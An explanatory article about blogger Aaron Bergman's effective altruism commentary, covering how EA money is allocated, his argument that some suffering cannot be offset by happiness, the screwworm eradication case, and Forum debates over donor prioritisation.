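# Aaron Bergman on the causes, funding and community of effective altruism

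## Who Aaron Bergman is and how effective altruism is funded

Aaron Bergman is a blogger and podcaster who writes about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. He comments on where the movement's money goes, how its members choose between causes, how they have dealt with the FTX and OpenAI affairs, and who gets into their conferences. Some of this commentary is in essays and podcasts, but much of it is in short posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where other members answer him and he sometimes changes his mind in the replies.

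Bergman's Forum profile outlines his career. He graduated from Georgetown University in December 2021 with degrees in economics and mathematics and a minor in philosophy. As a student, he founded and helped to lead Georgetown Effective Altruism. He has interned at the US Department of the Interior, at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, and at Nonlinear, a small EA organisation. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) lists a $70,000 grant to Bergman for research on EA and longtermism, with a decision date of March 2022. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now.

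Bergman has posted on LessWrong, the forum of the neighbouring rationalist community, since February 2021. Many of those posts first appeared on his blog, and their subjects range from the success of Wikipedia to the case for hypocrisy. He hosted the Georgetown group's podcast, *All Good*, with Kearney Capuano. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people in the movement, released an episode in which the two interviewed the makers of its podcast. Bergman has also hosted his own podcast, *Pigeon Hour*, which he describes as "Recorded conversations; a minimal viable pod". One episode fulfilled a promise he and some friends had made to record drunk if their online followers gave $10,000 to help animals. According to the episode's notes, the total had reached $28,945 by 9 March 2024.

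### Quick takes and karma

A quick take, formerly called a shortform post, is a short, informal post on the EA Forum. Each user's quick takes appear on a single page, with the replies underneath. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Bergman has kept adding to his page, *Aaron Bergman's Quick takes* (2022). Its highest-scoring post, from October 2024, is about OpenAI and has 173 karma. The next has 39, and the rest have 28 or fewer.

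Karma is a rough guide to how many people saw and liked a post, but a poor guide to whether the post is right. Bergman has had doubts about what it rewards, and in January 2023 he listed long, laborious Forum posts that he thought had never got the attention their authors' effort deserved.

He uses quick takes for things he has not finished. In October 2022 he posted an argument about moral uncertainty and said it deserved a real post, which he couldn't write at the time. The same month he reported there that the publisher of a well-known EA book had cut nothing from it, a null result he thought too slight for a full post. He dictated some of his quick takes. In May 2023 he recorded himself talking through an objection to that book, had an AI program turn the recording into prose, and published the edited text, the raw output and the transcript. A month later, in another note that ChatGPT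 had drafted from a recording, he complained that contributors still held themselves to intimidating standards even though the format was supposed to be casual. He proposed a new page called "EA Shorterform".

Bergman also corrects his mistakes in public. In February 2023 he tried to work out how much the abolition of slavery should raise one's estimate of how likely it had been. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, the estimate begins at one half and rises to two thirds after this one observation. Peter Wildeford, another Forum user, asked whether this was just Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result. Bergman agreed that it was, crossed out his objection to the rule, and explained that he had missed its assumption that all probabilities start out equally plausible.

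A quick take is decent evidence of what Bergman thought on a particular day, but weaker evidence of a settled position than an essay he completed. Anyone quoting a quick take should read the whole thread.

### The causes

EA money goes mainly to global health and development, animal welfare, and catastrophic risk. Global health and development covers cheap ways of preventing death and poverty in poor countries, such as mosquito nets. Animal welfare mainly concerns the treatment of animals on factory farms. Catastrophic risk, chiefly from advanced AI and engineered pandemics, appeals especially to longtermists because a large enough disaster could cut off the whole future. Donors also fund the movement's own student groups, conferences and research. Cause prioritization is the movement's term for comparing whole areas like these before looking at any particular charity.

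Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its staff judge a cause by its importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and its tractability (how much more progress extra money could buy). For example, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributes around a million deaths a year to lead poisoning, about as many as to malaria or tuberculosis, yet philanthropists had been spending only $10–15 million a year on it. The problem also appeared tractable. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent. Twelve partners later committed more than $125 million.

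That is the easy kind of case. Within global health and wellbeing, the staff try to translate different outcomes, such as a new vaccine or faster economic growth, into common terms. They find formal cost-effectiveness estimates less informative for a small reduction in the probability of a bioterrorist catastrophe, so they rely on qualitative comparison and ranking. Donors also can't determine by measurement alone how many hens out of cages are worth one child saved from malaria. That depends partly on evidence about hens and partly on what the donor thinks matters, which is why Bergman's moral views come up so often in arguments about his views on funding.

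### Who decides where the money goes

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving says it has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied just over $200 million of the 2025 total, so roughly four-fifths still came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

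Berger also described how the organisation has thought about dividing its budget. It considers the marginal dollar, meaning how much good the next dollar would do given what is already funded. If that dollar would do more good in farm animal welfare than in biosecurity, money should move from biosecurity to animal welfare until the next dollar would do equal good in either. Staff apply this within causes and "sometimes across" them. Berger now wants less attention on such trade-offs, because many of the best grants were far from the margin. Somebody first had to find a founder and more or less build an organisation, which was then an obvious thing to fund. Spending on technical AI safety, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, more than tripled from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

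The largest recent commitments, though, are to global health, a priority Bergman has criticised. They are made through GiveWell, which recommends health programmes on evidence of cost-effectiveness. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving had set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced further funding in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. This brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving had given to all causes by the middle of 2026. Of the new money, $2 billion is for malaria. One malaria grant from 2026 provided $62.6 million for more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets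 in four Nigerian states, or less than $4 a net.

Reid says the acceleration comes primarily from Tuna and Moskovitz, who have long preferred to spend faster. The organisation's staff also think the timing makes sense, because they expect much more money from other donors soon and charities need time to hire and plan before they can absorb it.

EA Funds works on a much smaller scale. Donors give to a fund devoted to one area, and its managers choose the grants. EA Funds started in 2017 and moved over $35 million in 2022 through its Animal Welfare Fund, its EA Infrastructure Fund (which supports the movement itself), its Global Health and Development Fund and its Long-Term Future Fund. It has since merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. According to Bergal and colleagues, Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future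 Fund's money in 2022, and the managers were trying to reduce that share.

In response to the same report, Forum readers asked how managers reach decisions. One manager guessed that they write out explicit numerical estimates for 5 to 20 percent of grants. Another said he or she more often compares a new proposal with a typical grant that is only just worth making. If the proposal costs, say, four times as much, the manager asks whether it would do more good than four of those grants. This comparison is quick, and it depends heavily on the manager's own judgement.

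The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 for a related reason. Its managers had decided to step back, and they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they believed donors had trusted them in particular. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over nine years. EA Funds has opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

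That leaves individual donors, who can give directly to a charity, follow GiveWell's recommendations or let a fund choose for them. EA Funds argues for using a fund, because people giving alone tend to hear about organisations with communications teams, which least need more money, and have to do the checking and paperwork for every gift. It acknowledges that some well-connected donors may choose better than the funds.

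Those donors may soon be small compared with new ones from AI companies. Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations, in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Bergman sees this as a reason for ordinary donors to act more like grantmakers. He wrote in a Forum comment that the new billionaires will never hear about the Twitter follower who could do something great with $1,000.

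### The values he listed in July 2023

Bergman sought advice on his own giving by opening a market titled "Where should I donate, under my values?" on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that users write. On 11 July 2023 he told Forum readers that he was pretty happy with how it was turning out. He called such markets "basically-fake", but reasoned that anyone willing to spend even play money on such an obscure question probably knew something about it. He gave the results "non-trivial weight" as one consideration among several, and suggested that people with more to donate try the same thing.

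Most prediction markets pay out on something anyone can check, such as an election result. Nothing comparable shows where Bergman ought to donate, so a trader may do best by guessing what will persuade him. The method is still an easy way to collect suggestions from people who have thought about the question, which is close to how he used it.

When a reader asked what the values were, Bergman gave a list. He holds "some flavor of hedonic utilitarianism", the view that the right act is the one that produces the best balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone who can feel either. He thinks nothing has value in itself except the pleasant or unpleasant quality of experience. He accepts moral uncertainty in principle but admits to being "pretty convinced". He is also a moral realist, meaning he thinks there are facts about right and wrong, though he doubts this matters much once the other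 items on the list are fixed.

Bergman calls himself a "suffering focused total utilitarian", a label he made up and finds annoying. A total utilitarian wants the world's total happiness minus suffering to be as high as possible. Bergman suspects that many, perhaps most, self-described total utilitarians give suffering too little consideration, and he doesn't much mind whether their mistake is factual or ethical. He departs from the standard view mainly by rejecting offsetability, the claim that enough happiness can morally outweigh any amount of suffering.

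Bergman wrote that longtermism "as explicitly defined" is true, but that he does not necessarily endorse the cluster of beliefs that tends to come with it. He did not say which beliefs he meant, but optimism about the future is a fair guess. Two months earlier, he had dictated an objection to an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, that the future will probably be good on balance. Someone can agree that the far future matters enormously and still fear that it will contain a great deal of misery.

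Bergman named no cause and concluded that "everything else is contingent". He thought whether his next dollar should go to bed nets, hen welfare or AI safety depended on how much each would change suffering and happiness, and he was willing to let people on a play-money website try to answer that question.

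## Comparing causes: extreme suffering, AI and global health

In his 2023 list of values, Bergman rejected the assumption donors usually make when comparing causes, that enough happiness can make up for any harm. His fullest argument against it is the essay *Utilitarians Should Accept that Some Suffering Cannot be "Offset"*, which he posted on 5 October 2025, according to EA Forum's *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025). The contest invited replies to an academic book on longtermism, and Bergman's essay came first out of 67. *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) lists William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote a well-known case for strong longtermism, among the judges. Bergman said the chance of changing the judges' minds had motivated him more than the prize money.

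### What utilitarianism commits people to

The essay makes a logical claim and a moral one, and the logical claim can be true even if the moral one is false. The logical claim is that total utilitarians don't have to accept offsetability. Bergman builds total utilitarianism from five premises:

- Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends on its consequences.
- Hedonic welfarism: only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters in itself.
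- Impartiality: wellbeing matters equally, whoever has it.
- Aggregation: the value of a world comes from combining the wellbeing of the individuals in it.
- Maximization: the best world is the one with the most combined wellbeing.

None of these premises specifies what kind of quantity wellbeing is. Bergman argues that people reach offsetability by adding a sixth premise, usually without noticing: that welfare behaves like the real numbers. A papercut might score −2 and a day at the beach 15. With real numbers, enough copies of any positive number will outweigh any negative one, so anyone who scores experiences this way has assumed that enough happiness can make up for torture.

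He offers a counterexample in which two whole numbers describe a world. The first counts episodes of catastrophic suffering, the second measures ordinary happiness, and each is added up separately across people. Worlds with a lower first number rank higher, and the second number only breaks ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the next. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical. A world at (0, 5) beats a world at (1, 1,000,000), and no amount of extra happiness in the second world would change that. Everyone still counts equally, and more happiness is still better.

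Bergman tentatively accepts ordinary arithmetic for durations and numbers of people, so that fifty people enjoying a massage is exactly 25 percent better than forty. He doubts that the same arithmetic applies to intensity, and that torture is some definite number of times worse than a pinprick.

Defenders of offsetability sometimes cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that if someone's preferences meet four conditions, each outcome can be given a real-valued score so that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest average score. Bergman rejects the condition called continuity. Given a wonderful world, a mediocre one and one that contains catastrophic torture, continuity requires some gamble between the wonderful world and the torture world to be exactly as good as the mediocre world for certain. Bergman thinks no such gamble exists, because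 any chance of the torture, however small, makes the gamble worse than the mediocre world. Someone with these preferences can still rank every option consistently and can't be tricked into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Bergman had misunderstood the theorem a few years earlier, in an argument with the blogger Matthew Adelstein. He quotes his old reply in the essay and calls its first sentence "totally incorrect".

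The logical claim holds up, given what Bergman means by aggregation. He says in a footnote that combining welfare need not be ordinary addition. A utilitarian who means ordinary addition has already assumed the sixth premise in accepting the fourth. One commenter more or less did this, saying he might define utilitarianism by the idea that enough good can offset any bad, but that is a dispute about what the word means. Bergman has shown that the mathematics can't settle whether torture is ever worth it.

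### Seventy years of torture

The moral claim, which he calls metaphysical, is that some suffering can't be offset by any amount of happiness. He asks readers to imagine being perfectly rational, knowing exactly what every experience feels like and caring only about their own pleasure and pain. They will live through everybody's life, so the best outcome for them is the one a hedonic utilitarian should choose. He then asks whether they would accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture in return for any amount of happiness afterwards, even bliss until the heat death of the universe.

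Bergman would refuse the deal, and he doesn't think becoming ideally rational would change his mind. He calls this an intuition pump, not a proof. If a reader follows the whole argument and would still honestly take the deal, he thinks they have found the real disagreement. One commenter wrote that he would take it "in a heartbeat".

He also argues that offsetability would permit creating a being that boils alive for a trillion years, as long as enough happy beings were created with it. Other moral theories sometimes permit suffering too, but to prevent worse suffering. Bergman adds that people who theorise about extreme pain are usually comfortable when they do it. Cluster headaches drive some people to suicide, and he quotes one patient who had thought about jumping off his building.

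This testimony is good evidence that comfortable people underestimate pain, but they may be just as bad at imagining bliss. Bruce Tsai, a friend of Bergman's who had commented on drafts, made a similar point. If someone refuses the torture just as firmly for ten billion years of bliss as for 10¹⁰⁰ years, they may not be registering the difference. In that case, their refusal doesn't show whether they would need an infinite amount of bliss to accept the torture or just a very large amount.

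But Bergman's conclusion has support beyond his thought experiment. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) uses principles about comparing whole populations to derive that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for suffering of a certain depth.

### The threshold dilemma

If happiness can offset a papercut but not the torture, there has to be a threshold between them. Bergman tries to make it less arbitrary by supposing that the amount of happiness needed to offset suffering approaches infinity as the suffering approaches the threshold. Suffering just short of it might take 10^(10^10) happy lives to offset, so the step from there to infinity looks small.

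Bergman originally wrote that once the required compensation grows without bound, some threshold is inevitable. Thomas Kwa, another Forum user, pointed out that this is wrong, since x², for instance, grows without bound but is finite for every finite x. Bergman agreed that he had made a "straightforward error". He therefore assumes the threshold rather than deriving it from the shape of the curve.

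Tsai put the most damaging case as a choice between two sequences of lives:

- A: 70 years of suffering beyond the threshold, then a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives.
- B: the same suffering minus one hour, then a trillion human lives and a trillion pig lives, all spent suffering just short of the threshold.

Bergman's view seems to favour B, because it contains one hour less of the suffering that nothing can offset. Avoiding that hour would outweigh two trillion lives changing from happiness to misery. Forum user EJT raised a more general version of this problem. The mildest suffering past the threshold is only slightly worse than the worst suffering short of it, yet no benefit to everyone else, however large, could justify moving someone from one to the other.

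Moving the threshold doesn't help much. If only the worst torture imaginable crosses it, people must accept enormous amounts of slightly less severe agony to prevent a little of that torture. If a broken hip crosses it, preventing broken hips takes priority over every ordinary good.

Bergman first offered three possible answers. Some version of his view might choose A, since he was less sure about trading suffering against suffering than about trading it against happiness. The right choice might be whatever an ideally rational person would pick. Or B might really be better, because suffering on one side of the threshold feels radically different from suffering on the other. After more thought, he moved away from the first two answers and wrote that he had "updated nontrivially (though certainly not all the way)" towards thinking he was wrong about the moral claim.

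Bergman was left with the idea that a small change in the physical cause of pain might produce an enormous change in how it feels. If small physical changes produce only small changes in feeling, he said, that "more or less disproves" his claim. An example from Tsai counts against him. Water at 35°C is easy to bear, but above 40°C it quickly becomes unbearable. Heat-sensing nerves only begin to fire at around 40°C, and more of them fire, and more often, as the water gets hotter, so what feels like a jump follows a gradual physical change. For reasons like this, suffering could get worse very steeply without ever becoming infinitely bad.

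Bergman holds that no amount of bliss can offset extreme suffering, but EJT suggested that a huge, finite amount could. Someone who thinks it takes trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to offset one second of a cluster headache would nearly always give the same practical advice as Bergman. The two views differ over very small risks. Bergman accepts that any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however tiny, should come first. EJT replied that a person choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would then have to work out which flavour carried less risk of extreme suffering, and could consider the taste only if the risks were exactly equal. EJT's view avoids this problem and seems better for anyone dividing a budget.

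### Why he does not want extinction

Bergman thinks longtermists should care most about how much extreme suffering the future will contain, though they often hope for one that is as large and happy as possible. He would put more money into preventing such suffering, including by reducing s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He would also be wary of creating vast populations that could suffer, even if most of their members would be happy.

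This invites the objection that he ought to want everyone dead. Bergman replies, mostly on practical grounds, that nobody can end all sentient life and stop it from returning. Killing every human would leave the wild animals, and if everything on Earth were killed, life could evolve again. An AI that took over might treat sentient beings worse than people do. He is also not certain of his ethics, and he values cooperating with people who disagree. He thinks irreversible acts need broad agreement, because otherwise whoever most favors one decides for everybody.

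The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell granted that nobody has the option of annihilating everything, but he objected to what the theory implies in principle. Every realistic future carries some risk of suffering past the threshold, so under the theory a painless end to everything would be better than even a broadly utopian future. He said a view with that result deserved close to no credence. Bergman admitted the result was counterintuitive but didn't think it was overwhelming evidence against his view. He accepted more eagerly that one being's suffering could, in principle, make a whole universe bad on balance. His denial that extinction would be good is therefore mainly about what people should do in the world as it is.

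Chappell also doubted that moral uncertainty could rescue the view. Bergman said he had no answer yet and pointed to his October 2022 quick take on the subject. MacAskill had considered someone split evenly between classical utilitarianism and strict negative utilitarianism. Both theories count suffering but only the first counts happiness, so MacAskill concluded that this person should give suffering twice the usual weight. Bergman objected that adding up weights in this way is already a total utilitarian's method. A suffering-focused person could do the same sum and still say that no amount of happiness makes up for severe suffering. Bergman proposed imagining the two theories bargaining over real outcomes. Each might end up controlling about half the resources, which for a donor would mean a separate budget for preventing suffering.

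### The futures MacAskill left out

In May 2023, Bergman objected to chapter 9 of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, more over facts than values. MacAskill argues that the future will probably be good because people deliberately use resources to get things they want, while most bad things are side effects and few people seek out misery for its own sake. He thinks the worst possible future (anti-eutopia) might be worse than the best possible future (eutopia) is good, but so much less likely that he expects the future to be positive overall.

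Bergman found this convincing but complained that it left out everything in between, where nobody is directing resources towards anything and nature runs on its own. Evolution produces animals that can feel, and an animal can lose all its future offspring in a second but can only gain offspring slowly. Bergman infers that evolution has probably made pain more prominent than pleasure in animals' lives. He also thinks human expansion would add to this suffering rather than replace it, because settlers would take energy, water and DNA with them.

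MacAskill says that comparing the two extremes is only a way to "make some progress". Bergman noticed that line when he went back to the chapter to draft a blog post, and he acknowledged it in the text he endorsed. In the unedited transcript, Bergman goes further and says that wild animals' lives are bad on balance and that it would be better for them not to exist. He left that claim out of the edited version, so it is weaker evidence of his considered view.

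He is right that a forecast of the future's value should include suffering nobody intends. Whether that makes the total negative depends on how much wild animals suffer and how many of them there will be. Human settlement has often destroyed wild habitat, so expansion might as easily reduce the number of wild animals.

The evolutionary reasoning later became a problem for Bergman. If natural selection made animals fear sudden loss, it may also have given people the feeling that suffering matters more than happiness, whether or not it does. In the 2025 essay, he conceded that this objection had some force, but replied that evolution also gave people the intuitions from which they worked out the rest of morality, and that this one may be correct too.

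### Invest now or save lives now

Bergman has also made an argument about AI that considers only the interests of people alive today and those born before AI transforms the economy. On 19 June 2023 he hypothesised that donors should invest money meant for large GiveWell-style health programmes, perhaps in technology shares, and spend it within 25 years, or possibly within one, on the same kind of people those programmes help. He thought AI had made it exceptionally hard to know how best to help anyone.

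He also worried about who would get the gains. Middle-class Westerners may own some shares, but most of the world's poor own none. If AI makes companies far richer without redistribution or immigration reform, the poor will be no better off. He suggested that Open Philanthropy could invest on their behalf. He added that its global health staff should look for AI projects that would help people and animals in the next few decades, because treating AI as a concern only for longtermists might waste good opportunities.

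Forum user MHR drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. MHR argued that if safe, transformative AI is likely within 25 years, living long enough to see it is worth a great deal, so donors should save as many lives as they can now.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $5,000 can save one child today or be invested and grow tenfold in ten years. If saving a life still costs $5,000 then, the invested money saves ten children. If AI has already ended the deaths that are cheap to prevent, the $50,000 saves none. Investing therefore saves more lives on average if the chance that lives can still be saved at that price is more than 1 in 10.

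MHR's argument changes this sum. Suppose that in the world where AI has ended such deaths, life is so good that each child who reaches it counts as five. Investing then does better than spending now only if the chance that cheap opportunities remain is above about 36 percent. If the investment only doubles, that chance must be above about 83 percent. Bergman's hypothesis therefore depends on both high returns and a world that stays bad for the poor. He predicted the second would happen by default, so MHR's reply doesn't refute him. But people who die of malaria while the money is growing can't benefit from it, and Bergman's post gives no estimate of how many would die.

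### The screwworm estimate

In October 2023 Bergman drew attention to the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of mammals and birds. Tackling it would help farmers, livestock and wild animals. He had heard about it from the biologist Kevin Esvelt on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The fly lays its eggs in open wounds, even ones as small as a tick bite. Esvelt said the pain is so bad that doctors give human patients morphine straight away.

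The United States and its neighbours cleared the fly from North and Central America by releasing huge numbers of sterile males. Females mate only once, so those that mate with a sterile male have no offspring. Esvelt thinks South America has too many flies for this method. He favours a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because most or all offspring inherit it.

His comparison with factory farming is simple multiplication. The last row changes one assumption, that the fly would otherwise survive for another million years.

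| Source of suffering | Calculation | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Screwworm for a million years | 10⁹ a year × 10⁶ years | 10¹⁵ |
| Factory farming for a century | Esvelt's total for broiler hens and pigs | 10¹³ |
| Screwworm, if it would disappear within a century anyway | 10⁹ a year × 10² years | 10¹¹ |

In Esvelt's version, the screwworm affects 100 times as many animals as a century of factory farming. If the fly would disappear within 100 years anyway, factory farming affects 100 times as many animals as the screwworm. The two affect equal numbers if the fly would otherwise last 10,000 years.

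Bergman wrote that if humanity might go extinct, collapse or lose control within ten years, people should eradicate the fly soon, because nobody may be able to do it later. This is a reason to take the longer period seriously, and it suggests weighting that period by its probability. If there is a 1 percent chance that the fly would otherwise survive for a million years, the expected number of victims is about 10¹³, the same as for a century of farming. Esvelt's ranking could therefore hold even if the million years is quite doubtful, provided the other numbers are right.

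Readers questioned the case for eradicating screwworm in *Potentially actionable opportunity*, a Forum thread about the same interview. One looked for support for the figure of a billion hosts a year and found only an infection rate from a sample of pigs. Another pointed out that an animal saved from screwworm still dies later, perhaps painfully, after extra months or years that may not be good, so the benefit is only the difference between the two lives. A third noted that people have eradicated just two diseases, smallpox and rinderpest, despite spending billions on others such as polio.

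Bergman had written that he would love to see someone, maybe himself, look into the idea properly. On 31 December 2024, he and nine others announced a group to do so. Screwworm Free Future's *Launching Screwworm-Free Future* described the group as volunteers who had met through Hive, a network for animal advocates. They wanted $15,000 for a part-time leader and could use up to $100,000. EA Forum's *Screwworm Free Future* names Tsai as a co-author of the announcement and lists a later post by the group advertising for a director.

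Gene Drive Network's *A Conversation with Maximillian Seunik, Screwworm Free Future* introduces Seunik, a public health scientist, as Screwworm Free Future's executive director. A fundraising page for the group shows $50,050 raised towards a goal of $106,339.

By then the fly was spreading north again. The barrier of sterile flies in Panama had failed, and in September 2025 officials found screwworm in Mexico, 70 miles from the American border. The US Department of Agriculture announced a $100 million fund for new ways to fight it, and Screwworm Free Future offered to help applicants, especially those working in South America. By July 2026 the department had chosen 40 projects covering sterile fly production, traps, treatments and preparedness, according to USDA's *New World Screwworm Grand Challenge*.

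Screwworm Free Future attributes the new political interest to the threat to American farming. It warns that without coordination, countries will defend their own borders and South America will remain infested.

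## How donors and grantmakers should choose

In a quick take of 15 August 2024, Bergman discussed an EA Forum user survey question about how much respondents trusted other users to be "genuinely interested in making the world better using EA principles". He said his own trust had fallen quite a bit over the past year. As far as he could tell, few donors who identify with EA give mostly or entirely to whatever they would themselves call the best recipient of a marginal dollar.

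A $1,000 gift barely changes how much a charity with a $1 million budget needs money, so if the first dollar does the most good there, the thousandth probably does too. A donor who splits the gift gives part of it to a charity they think does less good.

A donor breaks the standard by ranking one charity first and giving to another. Giving to a mediocre charity doesn't break it if the donor ranks that charity first, even if the ranking is badly wrong. Bergman's first version didn't make this clear, so he added an edit saying that he meant people who reason that EA principles favour one recipient and then give to a different one, not people who disagree about the best use of money. He guessed that few of them work out a ranking and then go against it. More often, he thought, they wouldn't claim that their money was going to the best possible place.

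Forum user JWS thought hardly anyone fits that description and asked for examples. JWS also suggested that the "best" thing to do, at least on a simple calculation, can differ from the "right" thing. A donor might accept that one charity does better on such a calculation and still think it right to support another, and only a fairly strict consequentialist has to see a contradiction in that.

Another user, Jason, objected to the standard itself. Suppose 100 donors each support five of 20 charities, so that the average charity has 25 donors. If each donor switches to a single favourite, the average falls to five. Total giving stays the same, but Jason thought EA charities already depended on too few donors. A charity that everybody ranks second would also get nothing. Jason added that donors who spread their money are partly deferring to the community's collective judgement, which may be better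 than their own.

Some of this fits within Bergman's standard. A charity that relies too heavily on one funder benefits more from a new donor, which is a reason to rank it higher. Coordination is harder to fit within the standard, because many donors who notice the same gap and fill it at once will together give more than is needed.

Bergman conceded points to both critics. He told Jason that he might have overestimated how many people in EA accept that they should direct money where they think it's needed most. He called JWS's distinction excellent and said that considerations like these might make "best" and "right" too hard to separate in practice. He also said he had "no doubt whatsoever" that other users wanted to make the world better, and that he was disputing only the words "using EA principles". JWS thought this helped, but pointed out that Bergman still hadn't shown anyone giving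 against their own ranking. Bergman had named no donor and cited no survey, so his claim about donors remains an impression.

### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

Bergman thought it mattered more whether most EA money met the standard than whether most donors did. He thought most of the money did not, because Open Philanthropy "continues to donate a majority of dollars to human global health and development". He based this on a chart he had made with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said sorting the grants into causes had taken some judgement.

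The charge is plausible for 2024. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, directed roughly $670 million that year, judging by its statement that the total then rose by over 50 percent to more than $1 billion. About $200 million of the 2024 money went to AI safety and biosecurity, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The remaining 70 percent or so covered farm animals, scientific research and American housing policy as well as human global health. The charities GiveWell recommends got $87 million, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Whether human global health received a majority depends on how much of the research and policy work one counts toward it.

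The charge doesn't fit 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals combined, about two-fifths of the total. AI safety and biosecurity received $416 million.

Both sides of the budget grew sharply in 2026. In July, Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). AI safety was also on track for more than $1 billion, and biosecurity had already received over $150 million. Those three sums exceed the $2 billion that the organisation was on track to give in total, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The shares are therefore rough, but human global health is probably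 near half.

Bergman's wider claim about EA money holds up roughly as well. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about 50 percent of the money goes to global health, 30 percent to catastrophic risks and 10 percent to animals. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell move about four-fifths of the total.

Anyone repeating Bergman's exercise should be careful with Open Philanthropy's public list of grants. Berger warned in March 2025 that it gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) thought the list might omit as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. A chart based on the list will therefore tend to exaggerate global health's share.

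### Hens against healthy years

Even a large majority for global health wouldn't show that Open Philanthropy was ignoring its own ranking. JWS pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied most of the money, seemed to believe sincerely in worldview diversification. Worldview diversification means splitting a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving it all to the option that one outlook ranks first. Bergman linked to Simnegar's (2023) essay *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* for the case that the split was wrong.

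"Neartermist" funding is meant to help people and animals alive now or soon. By Simnegar's count, Open Philanthropy had given an average of 17 percent of its neartermist funding to animals each year. Simnegar began with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop using eggs from caged hens seemed to spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. If each hen gets two years of life that is 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. GiveWell's top charity needed about $100 to save a year of human life. So $100 could buy either one human year or 10,000 hen years, and a donor who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen year should still prefer the hens by a factor of 100.

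Open Philanthropy later paid Rethink Priorities, a research group, to study how much animals' welfare matters compared with people's. Simnegar used that work to estimate that the campaigns are about 1,000 times better than the health charities, and argued that they remain better even after large discounts. They would still be ten times better if pleasure and pain made up only 1 percent of what matters in a human life, or if a unit of human welfare counted 100 times as much just because it is human. But a donor who accepts both discounts should judge the health charities ten times better. Simnegar considered views of this kind and found them dubious.

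Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grants, replied on the Forum that the organization estimated the gap to be within a factor of ten, well within the margin of error. It used lower moral weights than Rethink's, so it counted an animal's welfare for less relative to a person's. It also thought the campaigns had already won many of their easiest victories, so the next grant would do about a fifth as much good as the average in an analysis Simnegar had cited.

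Oehlsen also said the organisation hadn't focused on comparing hens with people directly. Each area had its own bar for grants, and worldview diversification largely determined how much money each area got. She was unsure whether this was right or whether the next dollar should do equal good in both areas.

This answer was candid, but the margin of error does little to defend the split. An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten could be too high or too low, so the uncertainty gives no reason to favour people over hens. The defence has to rest on worldview diversification. Oehlsen also declined to publish the moral weights because she didn't want readers to take such uncertain numbers too seriously. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the ranking that Bergman suspected the organisation of ignoring.

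One reader found it odd to pay for Rethink's research and then not use its numbers. Carl Shulman, who was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, answered that research can be worth buying even if it changes a budget only modestly. He also had a technical objection to the numbers, which this invented example illustrates: someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a hen's welfare matters as much as a person's and a 50 percent chance that it matters a thousandth as much.

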